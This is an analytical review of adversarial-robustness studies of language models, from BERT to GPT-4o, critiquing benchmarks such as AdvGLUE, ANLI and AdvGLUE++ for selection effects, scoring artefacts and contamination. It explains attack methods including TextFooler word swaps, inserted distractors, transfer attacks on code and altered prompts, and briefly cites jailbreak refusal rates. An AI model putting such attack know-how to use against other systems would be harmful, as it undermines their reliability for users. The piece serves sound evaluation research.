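Most of these comparisons use AdvGLUE, a benchmark that Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Adversarial GLUE*. It covers five GLUE tasks: deciding whether a film review is positive (SST-2), whether two questions from Quora ask the same thing (QQP), whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), and whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI and RTE).

The benchmark combines 14 methods. Five alter words. They include TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger, which introduces typing errors such as "bybble" for "bubble". Another five alter sentences by rephrasing them or adding a distraction, such as a random web address or the words "and true is true". The remaining four are collections of test cases that people wrote by hand or generated from templates.

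Wang, Xu and colleagues ran the automatic attacks against three surrogate models: BERT, RoBERTa (a version of BERT that Facebook trained on more text) and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. They kept an altered text only if it fooled all three. Word-level attacks could change at most 15% of the words, and sentence-level rewrites had to score among the most similar to their originals. Five crowd workers then labelled each remaining text, which entered the benchmark if at least four of them chose its original label.

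On film reviews, TextFooler flipped 95% of the surrogates' correct answers, but this filtering removed most of its successful rewrites. Of every 100, 64 failed to fool the other surrogates and another 11 changed too many words. Annotators rejected 16 of the remaining 25, so only 9 entered the benchmark.

Wang, Xu and colleagues' own breakdown doesn't support the claim in their summary that around 90% of automatically generated examples change the meaning or mislead human annotators. Only about 10% of the word-level examples, and nearer 5% on three of the five tasks, ended up with four votes for the original label, but the annotators never saw most of the others. The annotators rejected between 53% and 71% of the word-level examples they did judge, depending on the task.

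Some of those rejections reflect ordinary disagreement among annotators. Individual annotators correctly labelled about 89% of unaltered film reviews and 80% of unaltered MNLI pairs. If annotators erred independently, roughly 9% of unaltered reviews and 25% of unaltered pairs would fail the same four-vote rule. The alterations therefore probably caused most of the rejections, which supports Hauser and colleagues' doubts that such attacks preserve meaning.

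The filtering left some doubtful texts in the benchmark. One question asks which people "infected your life the most", where the original had "influenced", and the answer key still marks it as equivalent to a question about influence. About a third of the 4,978 test items weren't filtered because Wang, Xu and colleagues already considered them valid. These were the texts with added distractions and those written by hand or from templates. An AdvGLUE score therefore partly reflects texts that nobody altered to fool BERT but that may be hard for other reasons, such as "I think this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying."

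### The selection effect

Every filtered text had to fool all three surrogates, so the surrogates would score zero on these texts. Almost any other model will score higher, even if it is no more robust. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models each misclassify 300 of the same 1,000 altered reviews, and 150 of those reviews fool both. The models are equally robust on the full set. But a benchmark of the 300 reviews that fooled the first model would give the first 0% and the second 50%, and a benchmark of the 300 that fooled the second would reverse the scores.

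In AdvGLUE, Wang, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT again with a different random seed, which changes chance details of training such as the order of the examples. Averaged across tasks, the new copy correctly labelled 42% of TextFooler's texts, 45% of BERT-Attack's and 32% of the texts with typing errors. There is no reason to think the new seed made BERT more robust, so the texts exploited weaknesses partly peculiar to the surrogate copies used in the search. The retrained BERT is therefore a fairer baseline than the surrogates for a chat model that scores above zero on these texts, though still not a neutral one.

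Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge the concern that a model could top the ranking just by making different errors from the surrogates. They reply that their filtering selects weaknesses many models share. As evidence, they cite ELECTRA, another encoder, which averaged 42% on AdvGLUE compared with 50% for RoBERTa, even though the texts were selected to fool RoBERTa, not ELECTRA.

This is a reasonable reply, but ELECTRA's whole deficit comes from the two entailment tasks. It scored 15% on MNLI, compared with RoBERTa's 51%, and 23% on RTE, compared with RoBERTa's 45%. On the other three tasks it did as well or slightly better. This fits the earlier evidence that altered entailment pairs transfer between models more readily than altered film reviews. The size of the selection effect therefore probably varies by task.

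A higher score than BERT's on AdvGLUE shows that some of the texts that fool BERT don't fool the higher-scoring model. It doesn't show whether that model would resist new attacks. AdvGLUE++, a later extension of the benchmark, tests this for some newer models.

### Examples written by people

Adversarial NLI (ANLI) is another test made of examples that fooled BERT and its relatives, but people wrote these examples. Researchers at Facebook released it in 2020. They gave workers a passage and asked them to write a sentence whose relation to the passage a model would misjudge. They ran three rounds, training a stronger model on the collected sentences between rounds. Workers tried to fool BERT in the first round and RoBERTa models in the other two.

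One passage describes a Slovakian fashion model who has appeared twice on the cover of *Vogue Italia*. The worker added "Filipcikova lives in Italy." The passage neither supports this nor rules it out, but the language model answered that the two contradicted each other.

Fooling the model in ANLI took a plausible but unsupported inference rather than an odd synonym. This makes ANLI a harder test of understanding but a less direct test of adversarial robustness, because there is no unaltered version to compare with. A low score could mean that a model shares BERT's weakness or just that the questions are difficult. On the ANLI pairs in AdvGLUE, fine-tuned BERT-large got 13% right and fine-tuned DeBERTa-large, a stronger encoder from Microsoft, got 23%. Guessing would get 33%.

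### ChatGPT's results in February 2023

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic test of ChatGPT on these collections in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, using the 13 February 2023 version. They kept the test small because OpenAI did not yet offer an API for ChatGPT. They used AdvGLUE's public development set, which has 78 to 148 items per task, and 1,200 pairs from ANLI's third and hardest round. Each prompt described the task and listed the permitted answers but gave no solved examples.

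Their main encoder for comparison was a DeBERTa-large trained on entailment and applied to the tasks without further training. The table below adds error rates for encoders fine-tuned on each task, calculated from the accuracies Wang, Xu and colleagues measured on AdvGLUE's larger, hidden test set.

| Task | Items given to ChatGPT | ChatGPT, prompted | DeBERTa-large, trained on entailment only | DeBERTa-large, fine-tuned on the task | BERT-large, fine-tuned on the task |
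|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 148 | 39.9% | 66.9% | 42.1% | 67.0% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 78 | 18.0% | 39.7% | 39.6% | 62.1% |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 121 | 32.2% | 64.5% | 41.6% | 71.3% |
| Question answering (QNLI) | 148 | 34.5% | 46.6% | 42.2% | 60.2% |
| Entailment (RTE) | 81 | 24.7% | 60.5% | 21.1% | 59.5% |
| ANLI, third round | 1,200 | 55.3% | 69.3% | – | – |

Guessing would produce errors on 66.7% of the items in MNLI and ANLI, which have three labels, and on 50% in the other tasks.

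Wang, Hu and colleagues call their figures attack success rates, and their appendix gives the usual formula, which counts only texts that the model labelled correctly before they were altered. But the figures appear to be plain error rates on the altered texts. The clearest evidence comes from GPT-J and BLOOM, two older decoders in the same test. Both have a figure of 56.8% on RTE, where 46 of the 81 items are labelled "not entailment". A model that always answered "entailment" would get exactly those 46 wrong, which is 56.8%. GPT-J and BLOOM also have identical figures on the other five test sets, so they were probably repeating one answer throughout. Altering a text can't change such a model's answer, so its attack success rate under the formula would be zero. The figures for random guessing are consistent with either measure, because guessing would give the same numbers on both.

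ChatGPT's 32% error on the altered MNLI pairs includes any mistakes it would also have made on the original pairs, and the results don't include its scores on those originals. Other studies put the accuracy of ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary MNLI pairs between 57% and 89%, so the alterations could have raised ChatGPT's error substantially or not at all.

The evidence that the alterations themselves cause errors is stronger for film reviews. BERT-large labelled 93% of the original reviews correctly, which suggests they are easy to classify. On the filtered reviews, a single annotator disagreed with the majority only about 13% of the time, so ambiguity alone is unlikely to explain why ChatGPT got 40% wrong. Individual items can still be debatable. For example, ChatGPT labelled "i think you 're here for raunchy college humor" negative, but the answer key lists it as positive.

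ChatGPT's lead over DeBERTa also depends heavily on which version of DeBERTa it is compared with. Its error rate was 27 percentage points lower on film reviews and 36 points lower on RTE than that of the version trained only on entailment. Compared with the fine-tuned version, its error rate was 2 points lower on film reviews but 4 points higher on RTE. Because the samples are small, each of ChatGPT's AdvGLUE figures has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 points either way, and probably more, since several items can be alterations of the same original text. Its lead over the fine-tuned version is clearly larger than that only on duplicate questions, where it is about 22 points.

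So ChatGPT was at least roughly as good on these texts as the best fine-tuned encoder that Wang, Xu and colleagues had tested, without being trained on the labelled examples that encoder needed. That is impressive, but much less so than the original comparison suggests. ChatGPT's lead over fine-tuned BERT is 26 to 44 points, depending on the task, but the selection effect distorts this comparison most because BERT was one of the surrogates.

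T0, a model with 11 billion weights, was slightly more accurate than ChatGPT on the film reviews. It misclassified 36.5% of them, compared with ChatGPT's 39.9%, a difference of five reviews, according to Microsoft's project page for the study. The generative models' outputs also vary and need some cleaning by hand, according to the page, which makes small gaps even less certain.

On ANLI, where the sample is much larger, ChatGPT got 55.3% of the pairs wrong, which is better than chance and better than DeBERTa's 69.3%. Pairs that people wrote to fool RoBERTa in 2020 were evidently also hard for a much larger model of a different design. Without a baseline, however, it is unclear how many of ChatGPT's errors come from a weakness it shares with RoBERTa.

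### Chinese texts

Two studies suggest that transfer depends on the language. In *中文对抗攻击下的 ChatGPT 鲁棒性评估* (an evaluation of ChatGPT's robustness under Chinese adversarial attacks), 张云婷 (Zhang Yunting) and colleagues (2025) altered Chinese news items and reviews with nine attack methods that, like TextFooler, rank words by importance. In one example, replacing a phrase for "the price is cheap" with a shorter synonym changes a model's classification of a favourable review from positive to negative.

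ChatGPT's robustness score was nearly 20% higher than that of a Chinese version of BERT, but the most effective attack still succeeded against ChatGPT more than 40% of the time. Some of the difference in scores may come from the scoring method. For a model that returns probabilities, the score takes into account both the attack success rate and how often the model is confidently wrong. Zhang Yunting and colleagues may have scored BERT this way, but ChatGPT returned only labels, so its score is based on the success rate alone.

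*ChatGPT in threefold* (2025) used ChatGPT itself to propose word changes to English and Chinese texts, then used the altered texts in a transfer attack on ChatGPT. ChatGPT resisted the English texts but was vulnerable to the Chinese ones, with a success rate above 30%. ChatGPT may be worse at Chinese, or the Chinese edits may have changed the meaning more often. The two papers use the same underlying scoring idea, so they may not be fully independent evidence.

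### Altered computer code

The clearest transfer figures for GPT-4 and Claude 2 come from computer code altered to fool a small sequence-to-sequence model, not BERT. In *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a model with 48 million weights, trained to predict a Python function's name from its body. The attack had access to the model's weights and could change up to five places in a function, for instance by renaming variables or inserting print statements and code that never runs.

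Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 functions that the small model had named correctly and gave chat models the original and altered versions. To make the task manageable, they included in each prompt a few solved examples and a list of 500 possible names, including the right one. They then calculated a true attack success rate for each model.

| Model | Originals named correctly | Attack success rate, no defence | With examples of altered code | With a hand-written instruction to undo the edits | With an instruction written by GPT-4 |
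|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small source model | 100% | 44.76% | – | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.7% | 29.49% | 30.15% | 24.71% | 6.07% |
| GPT-4 | 67.0% | 21.04% | 14.63% | 16.57% | 3.86% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 47.4% | 25.11% | 9.70% | 19.20% | – |
| Claude 2 | 59.6% | 22.99% | 10.91% | 20.97% | – |

This design avoids the main selection effect in AdvGLUE because Zhang and colleagues kept the altered functions whether or not they had fooled the small model, which still named more than half of them correctly. The edits succeeded against GPT-4 about half as often as against the model they targeted. An attacker can therefore get substantial transfer to GPT-4 from a search that takes little compute on a tiny model.

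It is less clear that GPT-4 shares the small model's specific weaknesses. The study has no control with random edits of the same kinds, and any clutter might lower accuracy. It also doesn't report whether the same functions fooled both models. Renaming variables also removes clues to a function's name, so some altered functions may be harder for anyone to name, even though they run as before.

The defences changed only the prompt. Showing the model some altered functions with their correct names roughly halved the attack's success rate against Claude 2 but did not help GPT-3.5. Telling the model to remove the print statements and dead code before answering helped a little. The best defence was an instruction that GPT-4 wrote itself after being shown pairs of original and altered code and a description of the possible edits. With that instruction, GPT-4 misnamed 3.86% of the altered functions.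 It also misnamed about 5% of the originals that it had previously named correctly, so the edits no longer did any measurable harm.

These prompts worked against an attack whose edits the defender already knew. Most of those edits are also easy to recognise and undo. For example, code that never runs can be deleted without changing what a program does. But a model reading "decent service" in a review cannot tell whether the customer originally wrote "great".

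## Do the tests measure robustness, or something else?

Many of the published tests measure other things along with robustness. A model can lose marks because the scoring program did not recognise its answer, because it was already bad at the task on the unaltered texts, or because the altered texts were harder than the ordinary ones for every model. The usual summary figures combine these effects. The studies below cover models from BERT to GPT-4o and Qwen3, but none of the flagship models of 2026.

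### Successive versions of the same model

In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023) asked whether chat models become more robust as their developers release new versions. They have since extended the study, which now covers three dated versions of GPT-3.5, four of GPT-4, three of GPT-4o, and several generations of Llama and Qwen.

Each of Liu and colleagues' classification prompts has an instruction, which describes the task and lists the permitted answers, and a test item to classify. Some also include three solved examples. The researchers altered these parts separately and in combination. One altered instruction has the random string "5yWbBXztUY" after the word "negative". One altered film review says that audiences would be "jovial", instead of "happy", to hear certain actors read the phone book.

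The classification part of Liu and colleagues' study is a static test, because it reuses alterations made against surrogate models rather than the models under test. The altered instructions come from PromptBench, the collection behind the PromptRobust study, and their surrogates include T5 and UL2, two older models from Google. The altered test items come from AdvGLUE, whose surrogates were BERT and RoBERTa. Liu and colleagues reused existing material because querying GPT models for several weeks was already expensive.

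The main result is that newer versions were not steadily more robust. On classification, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 did best, followed by the January 2024 version, and the November 2023 version did worst. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 did worse than its three predecessors on most datasets. The three versions of GPT-4o hardly differed on film reviews. Without solved examples, each scored 29% to 32% lower on the altered reviews than on ordinary ones. Among the 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, the newest version's scores usually dropped more than those of the version before it.

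The ranking changed when Liu and colleagues tested jailbreaks. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the worst at classification, was the best at refusing forbidden requests. It refused 56% of the time against one automated jailbreak method, compared with 14% for the June version and 25% for the January version. So whether a new version counts as more robust depends on the kind of attack and, in this case, on what the classification scores were measuring.

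### Wrong answers and unrecognised answers

The film review results are the clearest warning sign. In the test below, Liu and colleagues changed only the instruction, not the reviews. The last two columns are calculated from the scores in their text.

| GPT-3.5 version | Score with clean instruction | Score with altered instruction | Points lost | Performance drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 87.4% | 55.6% | 31.8 | 36% |
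| November 2023 | 18.9% | 3.8% | 15.1 | 80% |
| January 2024 | 74.2% | 43.0% | 31.2 | 42% |

The drop rate for the November version is (18.9 − 3.8) / 18.9, or 80%, which makes it look about half as robust as the others, yet it lost only half as many points as they did. Neither figure is good evidence about robustness, because the model scored only 18.9% before any alterations, on a task with two possible answers where random guessing would score about 50%. Liu and colleagues don't explain the low score, but the model may often have failed to follow the answer format. A model gets no credit if it replies with a comment on the review or a label the program doesn't expect, even if it has understood the review.

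The results with three solved examples in the prompt fit this explanation but don't prove it. With the examples, altering the instruction produced drops of only 1% for the June version, 8% for November and 1% for January. The examples show the model what an answer should look like, but they also convey the task, so they may help a model that would otherwise have misunderstood an altered instruction. Either way, the large drops in the table don't show that GPT-3.5 is easily fooled about whether a review is favourable.

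The drop rate is also very sensitive to the clean score. For the January version, Liu and colleagues give a clean score of 74.2% in one place and 58.3% in another. Their table of drop rates lists 26%, which matches the lower score, since (58.3 − 43.0) / 58.3 ≈ 26%, so the 74.2% is probably a mistake. If so, the January version has the smallest drop rate of the three, although the June version was more accurate with both the clean and the altered instruction. A developer who chose by drop rate alone would then pick the less accurate model, and Liu and colleagues warn against judging versions this way.

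Long labels cause a similar problem. One of the expected answers in the question-answering task is "not_entailment", which the Llama tokenizer splits into five tokens. A model must produce all five to get credit, whereas the label "positive" may take only one. Liu and colleagues found that Llama models often expressed the right meaning in other words, or reached the output limit before producing the label.

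This can make an attack appear to help. When Liu and colleagues altered every part of the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama 3 had a drop rate of −634% on the question-answering task. Its score under attack was more than seven times its clean score, so the clean score must have been below 14%, again on a task with two possible answers. The altered prompts presumably happened to produce the expected label more often.

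A model can also appear to have a stable level of robustness when its recorded answers don't depend on the text. On the entailment task RTE, most versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had the same drop rate of 19.7% on altered pairs when the prompt included examples, and many Llama models had a drop rate of −24.6%. Such different models are unlikely to lose exactly the same share of their accuracy by chance. A likely explanation is that the scoring program recorded one label for every pair, either because the model always gave that label or because the program misread its answers.

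The numbers fit this explanation. On AdvGLUE's public RTE set, a model that always answers "entailment", as GPT-J and BLOOM apparently did, scores 43.2%. For that to be a drop of 19.7%, about 53.8% of the clean pairs would have to be labelled "entailment". A model that always gave the other answer would score 56.8%, and for that to be a drop of −24.6%, about 54.4% of the clean pairs would have to be labelled "entailment". The two calculations use different models' results and give nearly the same mix of labels. If the explanation is right, these drop rates only compare the mix of labels in two test sets and give no information about the models.

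Some of the results hold despite these objections. With three examples and a clean instruction, the GPT-4o versions still scored 24% to 31% lower on altered film reviews than on ordinary ones. Altering the instruction instead lowered their scores by less than 1%, so format failures are unlikely to explain the larger drops. But the ordinary reviews come from GLUE as a whole, not just from the reviews that were altered. AdvGLUE also includes texts selected because they fooled encoders and others written to be difficult. Some of GPT-4o's drop may therefore come from harder reviews rather than from the edits.

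Better scoring would remove most of the format problem. With an open-weight model, researchers can choose the permitted label that the model gives the highest probability, so every answer is a valid label. They can use short labels, such as A and B, to avoid penalising an answer for its length. If a service returns only text, they can report unrecognised replies separately from wrong ones. They should also test the original and altered versions of the same items, so that a difference in difficulty or in the mix of labels is not mistaken for an effect of the attack.

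### Points lost and shares lost

*How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) is one of the broadest early comparisons between a GPT model and fine-tuned encoders. It covers 21 datasets, about 116,000 test samples and 66 ways of altering a text. The main model was text-davinci-003, an instruction-tuned GPT-3.5 model. The researchers ran each test with three prompt wordings and averaged the results.

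Chen and colleagues took the alterations from TextFlint, a toolkit that mostly changes texts by fixed rules, because running a search-based attack on every sample would have taken too many resources. This also avoids most of AdvGLUE's selection effect, because the texts weren't selected for having fooled BERT. But rule-based changes are weaker evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

Their results show that the choice of measure can change the ranking. The table gives accuracy for the entailment task and F1 for the other two. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines how much of the correct answer a model finds with how much of its answer is correct. The last two columns are calculated from the scores.

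| Task and alteration | Model | Original | Altered | Points lost | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation extraction, with an inserted clause | GPT-3.5, no examples | 20.4 | 18.8 | 1.6 | 8% |
| | BERT, fine-tuned | 68.0 | 51.0 | 17.1 | 25% |
| Entailment (MNLI), with an added sentence | GPT-3.5, no examples | 64.3 | 34.0 | 30.2 | 47% |
| | BERT, fine-tuned | 84.4 | 55.3 | 29.1 | 34% |
| Reading comprehension, with added distracting sentences | GPT-3.5, no examples | 66.8 | 55.6 | 11.3 | 17% |
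| | GPT-3.5, three examples | 89.6 | 68.0 | 21.6 | 24% |
| | BERT, fine-tuned | 87.1 | 32.5 | 54.6 | 63% |

Relation extraction means identifying how two people or things in a sentence are connected, for instance that one is the other's employer. GPT-3.5 did so poorly on this task, even with the original sentences, that its score had little room to fall. Altering the sentences lowered its score by 8% and BERT's by 25%, which makes GPT-3.5 three times as robust by drop rate. But BERT's score on the altered sentences was still more than twice GPT-3.5's score on the original ones.

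On entailment, the two models lost almost the same number of points, but the drop rate favours BERT because BERT started higher. The drop rate still understates the difference, because GPT-3.5 fell to 34%, about what guessing would score on a task with three labels, and could hardly have fallen further. A fairer calculation divides the points lost by how far the clean score was above chance. GPT-3.5 started about 31 points above chance and lost 98% of that lead, while BERT started 51 points above chance and lost 57%.

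The reading-comprehension result is much stronger evidence in GPT-3.5's favour. With three examples, GPT-3.5 scored higher than BERT on the original passages and more than twice as high on the altered ones, so it was ahead on every measure. On the same task, the drop rate also misranks two ways of using GPT-3.5. It was lower without examples, but the model answered questions on the altered passages better with them.

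Other comparisons in the study don't test robustness in the sense used for BERT. In one, Chen and colleagues took sentence pairs that meant the same thing and replaced words with their antonyms, which changed the correct answer for every pair from "same meaning" to "different meaning". Fine-tuned BERT scored 0% on the altered pairs, showing that it missed important changes. GPT-3.5 scored 54% without examples, but a model could score 100% by always answering "different".

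Results from an older GPT-3 model support this concern. On another set, in which the alteration changed the numbers in a sentence, the model scored 98% when given three examples, but only 54% on ordinary pairs from the same collection. This is probably because it tended to answer "different", or because the changed numbers made the right answer obvious. To test whether a model detects a change of meaning, researchers need to mix these pairs with altered pairs whose sentences still mean the same thing.

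The wording of the prompt also greatly affected the results. Chen and colleagues added opinions about other aspects to restaurant reviews, then asked GPT-3.5 for the reviewer's opinion of one aspect, such as the food. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 averaged 55% on the altered reviews, with a standard deviation of 20 points across three wordings. With three examples, the average rose to 89% and the standard deviation fell to about 8 points. If the test had used only one wording and no examples, the weakness could have appeared anywhere from mild to severe.

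Some apparent errors again came from the list of permitted answers. On long film reviews, GPT-3.5 often answered "neutral", but the answer key allowed only positive and negative. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model had learned a three-label version of the task during instruction tuning. "Neutral" may even be a sensible answer when an attack has weakened a review's strongest words, but the program still counts it as an error.

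### A comparison that rests on seven texts

In *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025) found that TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 48% to 3%, while attacks on RoBERTa and Flan-T5 never succeeded. Flan-T5 is a small instruction-tuned model from Google, so if the result were sound, it might suggest that instruction tuning protects a model from word swaps.

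BERT labelled 48 of 100 film reviews correctly, about what guessing between the two possible labels would score. In other studies, properly fine-tuned BERT models labelled 84% to 93% of such reviews correctly. Gidatkar and colleagues describe no fine-tuning on the task, so the classification layer may still have had its random starting weights. Its correct answers would then be lucky guesses, often with the two labels' probabilities so close that almost any edit might flip the answer. TextFooler flipped 45 of the 48 correct answers, but this is little evidence of how BERT behaves once it has learned the task.

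The RoBERTa result rests on even less evidence. Gidatkar and colleagues tested RoBERTa on 20 texts and attacked the seven it answered correctly, without success. They used BERT-Attack for this test instead of TextFooler, and they describe the task as answering questions about Wikipedia passages, not labelling film reviews. They give RoBERTa's clean accuracy as 35% in one table and 20% in another. If 20% is right, they attacked only four texts.

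Seven failures cannot show that an attack never works. An attack that works on a third of all texts would still fail on all seven with probability (2/3)⁷, or about 6%, and on all four in a set of four with probability of about 20%.

Flan-T5's clean accuracy was also 35%. It and RoBERTa may each have given the same answer to every input, which would produce an attack success rate of 0% however weak the model was. The published figures don't show whether this happened.

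Gidatkar and colleagues also treat the 240 queries per attack on RoBERTa as a measure of how much computation its defences need, but the queries measure the attacker's effort. RoBERTa had no added defence and did no extra work to resist the attack.

The study therefore gives no usable evidence about whether Flan-T5 or RoBERTa is harder to fool than BERT. A fair version would fine-tune all three models on the same reviews, check that each labels most of them correctly, and run TextFooler with the same settings on several hundred correctly labelled reviews per model.

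### Fine-tuned models against prompted ones

Chen and colleagues compared fine-tuned encoders with a GPT model given only a prompt and at most a few examples. Most comparisons between BERT and chat models do the same. Training on thousands of labelled texts from the same collection helps the fine-tuned model on ordinary test texts, but also exposes it to that collection's shortcuts.

Fine-tuning may make a model easier to attack. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* reports that adapting models to a new task often made them more vulnerable even as it improved their ordinary accuracy. It tested BERT, RoBERTa and three decoder families (GPT-2, Gemma and Phi) on detecting hate speech and political and gender bias. The effect was smaller in larger models. So if a prompted GPT model resists an attack better than fine-tuned BERT, that may be because nobody fine-tuned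 it for the task.

To separate these explanations, researchers could prompt one copy of an open-weight chat model to classify film reviews, and fine-tune a second copy and BERT on the same labelled reviews. They would run the same attack from scratch against each model, with the same limits on edits and queries. Comparing the two copies of the chat model would show the effect of fine-tuning, and comparing the fine-tuned copy with BERT would show how the models differ when both have learned the task in the same way.

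Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered reviews labeled correctly, could still differ between the three. It would help to save BERT and the fine-tuned chat model at several stages of training, then compare versions with similar clean accuracy.

### Test texts in the training data

GLUE and AdvGLUE are public, and chat models learn from large amounts of web text, so a model may have seen some of the test items, perhaps with their labels. Liu and colleagues judged the overlap with their own test to be small, but they point out that OpenAI and Meta have not released their training data, so nobody outside those companies can check properly.

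This contamination can bias a result in either direction. As an invented example, suppose a model would label 85% of new reviews correctly and 70% of altered ones, a relative drop of 18%. If it has memorised some of the original reviews, its score on unaltered reviews might rise to 95%. The drop would then appear to be 26%, and the model would seem less robust than it is. If it has instead memorised some of the altered reviews, its score on those might rise to 80%, and the drop would appear to be only 6%.

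A model might also label an altered review correctly because its training data included the original review and its label. That would protect it from the attack in this test but not on a new review. This becomes more plausible as the test set ages, so a newer model's better score on AdvGLUE may come partly from the greater chance that its training data included the test set.

The remedy for memorisation is to test models on texts written after their training data was collected. Researchers would label these texts, alter them, have people check that the labels still hold, and keep both versions private until the test is over. They could also run the public test for comparison. If a model did much better on the public items than on new ones that people find equally hard, memorisation would be a likely reason.

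### Models that change during a study

Companies update their chat models, sometimes without changing their names. Liu and colleagues count 28 updates to ChatGPT in OpenAI's release notes and suspect that the company also makes smaller, unannounced changes. They therefore repeated their classification tests every week from 22 January 2024, using the general names for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 instead of dated versions.

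On 16 February, OpenAI switched the general name for GPT-3.5 from the June 2023 version to the January 2024 one. A researcher who tested clean instructions on film reviews the day before and altered ones the day after would have seen the score fall from 87.4% to 43.0%, according to Liu and colleagues' figures. That relative drop of 51% is larger than the drop for either version alone, and part of it would have come from the change of version rather than the attack.

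Requesting a dated version of the model avoids this mistake, as does sending the clean and altered prompts in random order within the same few hours. Repeating a small, fixed set of clean prompts throughout the study would help reveal unannounced changes. Even with these steps, once a company withdraws a model, others can't repeat the test without a copy of the weights. Including at least one open-weight model in a study of closed models keeps part of the study repeatable, and publishing every prompt and reply lets others rescore the answers even when they can no longer query the model.

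## What happens when the same attack methods are aimed at chat models?

TextFooler and similar methods still find damaging edits when researchers run them against chat models instead of BERT. In one set of experiments, word-swapping attacks run directly against ChatGPT lowered its scores by at least about twice as much as the same attacks prepared on other models. It is less certain how much real weakness such figures show, because some of the edits may have changed the correct answer, leaving the answer key wrong. The newest chat model in these tests is GPT-4o, from 2024.

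### Why a fresh attack is a stronger test

A static test usually shows the model only one altered version of each text, so a model that answers correctly might still be fooled by another permitted version. If the altered texts keep their correct labels, a score of 78% on a static test means that at least 22% of the texts have a version that fools the model, and the true share could be much higher.

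An attack run directly on a chat model tries many versions of each text and uses the model's responses to choose the next one, so it can find weaknesses that no surrogate shares. Where a direct attack isn't practical, the next best option is to run the search on a similar model and try the resulting texts on the target. This is still a transfer test, but a surrogate built and trained like the target should share more of its weaknesses than BERT does.

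A stronger search also makes wrong labels more harmful, so its results need more careful checking. The attack counts a success whenever the model's answer differs from the original label, even if the rewording has changed the correct answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of the possible rewordings change the correct answer and the attack tries 100 per text. If these chances are independent, the attack will try at least one such rewording on about 87% of texts (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). It would then appear to succeed 87% of the time against a model that never made a mistake, while a static test with one random rewording per text would show an error rate of only 2%.

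### Word swaps prepared on open chat models

*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on AdvGLUE and a new collection, AdvGLUE++. The AdvGLUE++ texts came from running five word-level attacks, including TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger, against three open chat models: Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna. Alpaca has 7 billion parameters and was trained on instructions and responses collected by prompting GPT-3.5. Vicuna has 13 billion and was trained on conversations that users had shared online. StableVicuna is Vicuna with added preference training.

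The attacks needed one main change to work on these chat models. On BERT, they used the output of the classification layer. For the chat models, Wang and colleagues replaced that output with the probability the model assigned to each permitted answer, given the prompt.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received only the finished texts from the attacks, which were not run against either model. The table shows how accurately GPT-4 labelled these texts and gives averages for both models.

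| Surrogate | Film reviews | Duplicate questions | Entailment (MNLI) | Question answering (QNLI) | Entailment (RTE) | GPT-4 average | GPT-3.5 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and relatives (AdvGLUE) | 69.9% | 92.2% | 70.0% | 80.2% | 88.8% | 78.18% | 67.37% |
| Alpaca | 77.2% | 23.1% | 65.7% | 57.5% | 48.6% | 55.64% | 49.23% |
| Vicuna | 84.6% | 68.8% | 47.4% | 76.4% | 45.3% | 58.99% | 50.42% |
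| StableVicuna | 78.6% | 51.0% | 71.4% | 65.4% | 51.8% | 63.34% | 59.73% |

The averages also include a second MNLI test set, which the table leaves out.

GPT-4's average fell by more than 22 points when the surrogate changed from BERT and its relatives to Alpaca, so a static score depends heavily on the model that the texts were made against. Someone who saw only the AdvGLUE result might have concluded that GPT-4 handles word swaps fairly well.

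AdvGLUE also contains distractions and handwritten examples, so comparing one attack method at a time is fairer. Averaged across tasks, GPT-4 got 25% of the TextFooler texts in AdvGLUE wrong. Its error rate was 41% on TextFooler texts aimed at Alpaca, 57% on those aimed at Vicuna and 29% on those aimed at StableVicuna. For BERT-Attack, the error rate rose from 24% on AdvGLUE to 52%, 51% and 39% for the same three models, in the same order. Wang and colleagues call these figures attack success rates but define them as one minus accuracy, which is the error rate.

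Answers outside the permitted list can't explain the fall. On AdvGLUE++, GPT-4 gave such answers less than 1% of the time, and GPT-3.5 less than 4%. Some of the failures on AdvGLUE also look like plain classification errors. In one film review, replacing "experienced" with "skilled" made GPT-4 change its answer.

But the fall varied widely across tasks. GPT-4 did better on all three new sets of film reviews than on AdvGLUE's, perhaps because the new sets contain only word-level edits. It did worst at identifying duplicate questions in the set made by attacking Alpaca, where it scored 23%, less than half of what guessing would achieve. Leaving that task out of both averages shrinks the gap between AdvGLUE and the Alpaca set from about 22 points to 13.

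A score so far below chance could mean that GPT-4 shares a weakness with Alpaca, or that many answers in the key are wrong. TextFooler had already made answers wrong on this task with swaps such as "mechanised engineer". GPT-3.5 also scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on all three new sets of duplicate questions, although GPT-4 had led by 10 points on AdvGLUE's set. If the key were reliable, the stronger model would probably have kept some of that lead.

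People may have checked AdvGLUE++ less thoroughly than AdvGLUE. When Wang and colleagues introduce AdvGLUE++, they say that the attacks preserve meaning but describe no human validation like AdvGLUE's. Some of the apparent advantage of using a chat model as the surrogate may therefore come from less reliable labels.

The reported performance drops probably don't isolate the effect of the edits, because they appear to compare altered texts with the originals of other texts. For GPT-4, the drops on the three new sets all imply the same clean accuracy, about 87.6%, which is its score on the original texts behind AdvGLUE. It is very unlikely that the originals behind each new set would all give the same figure.

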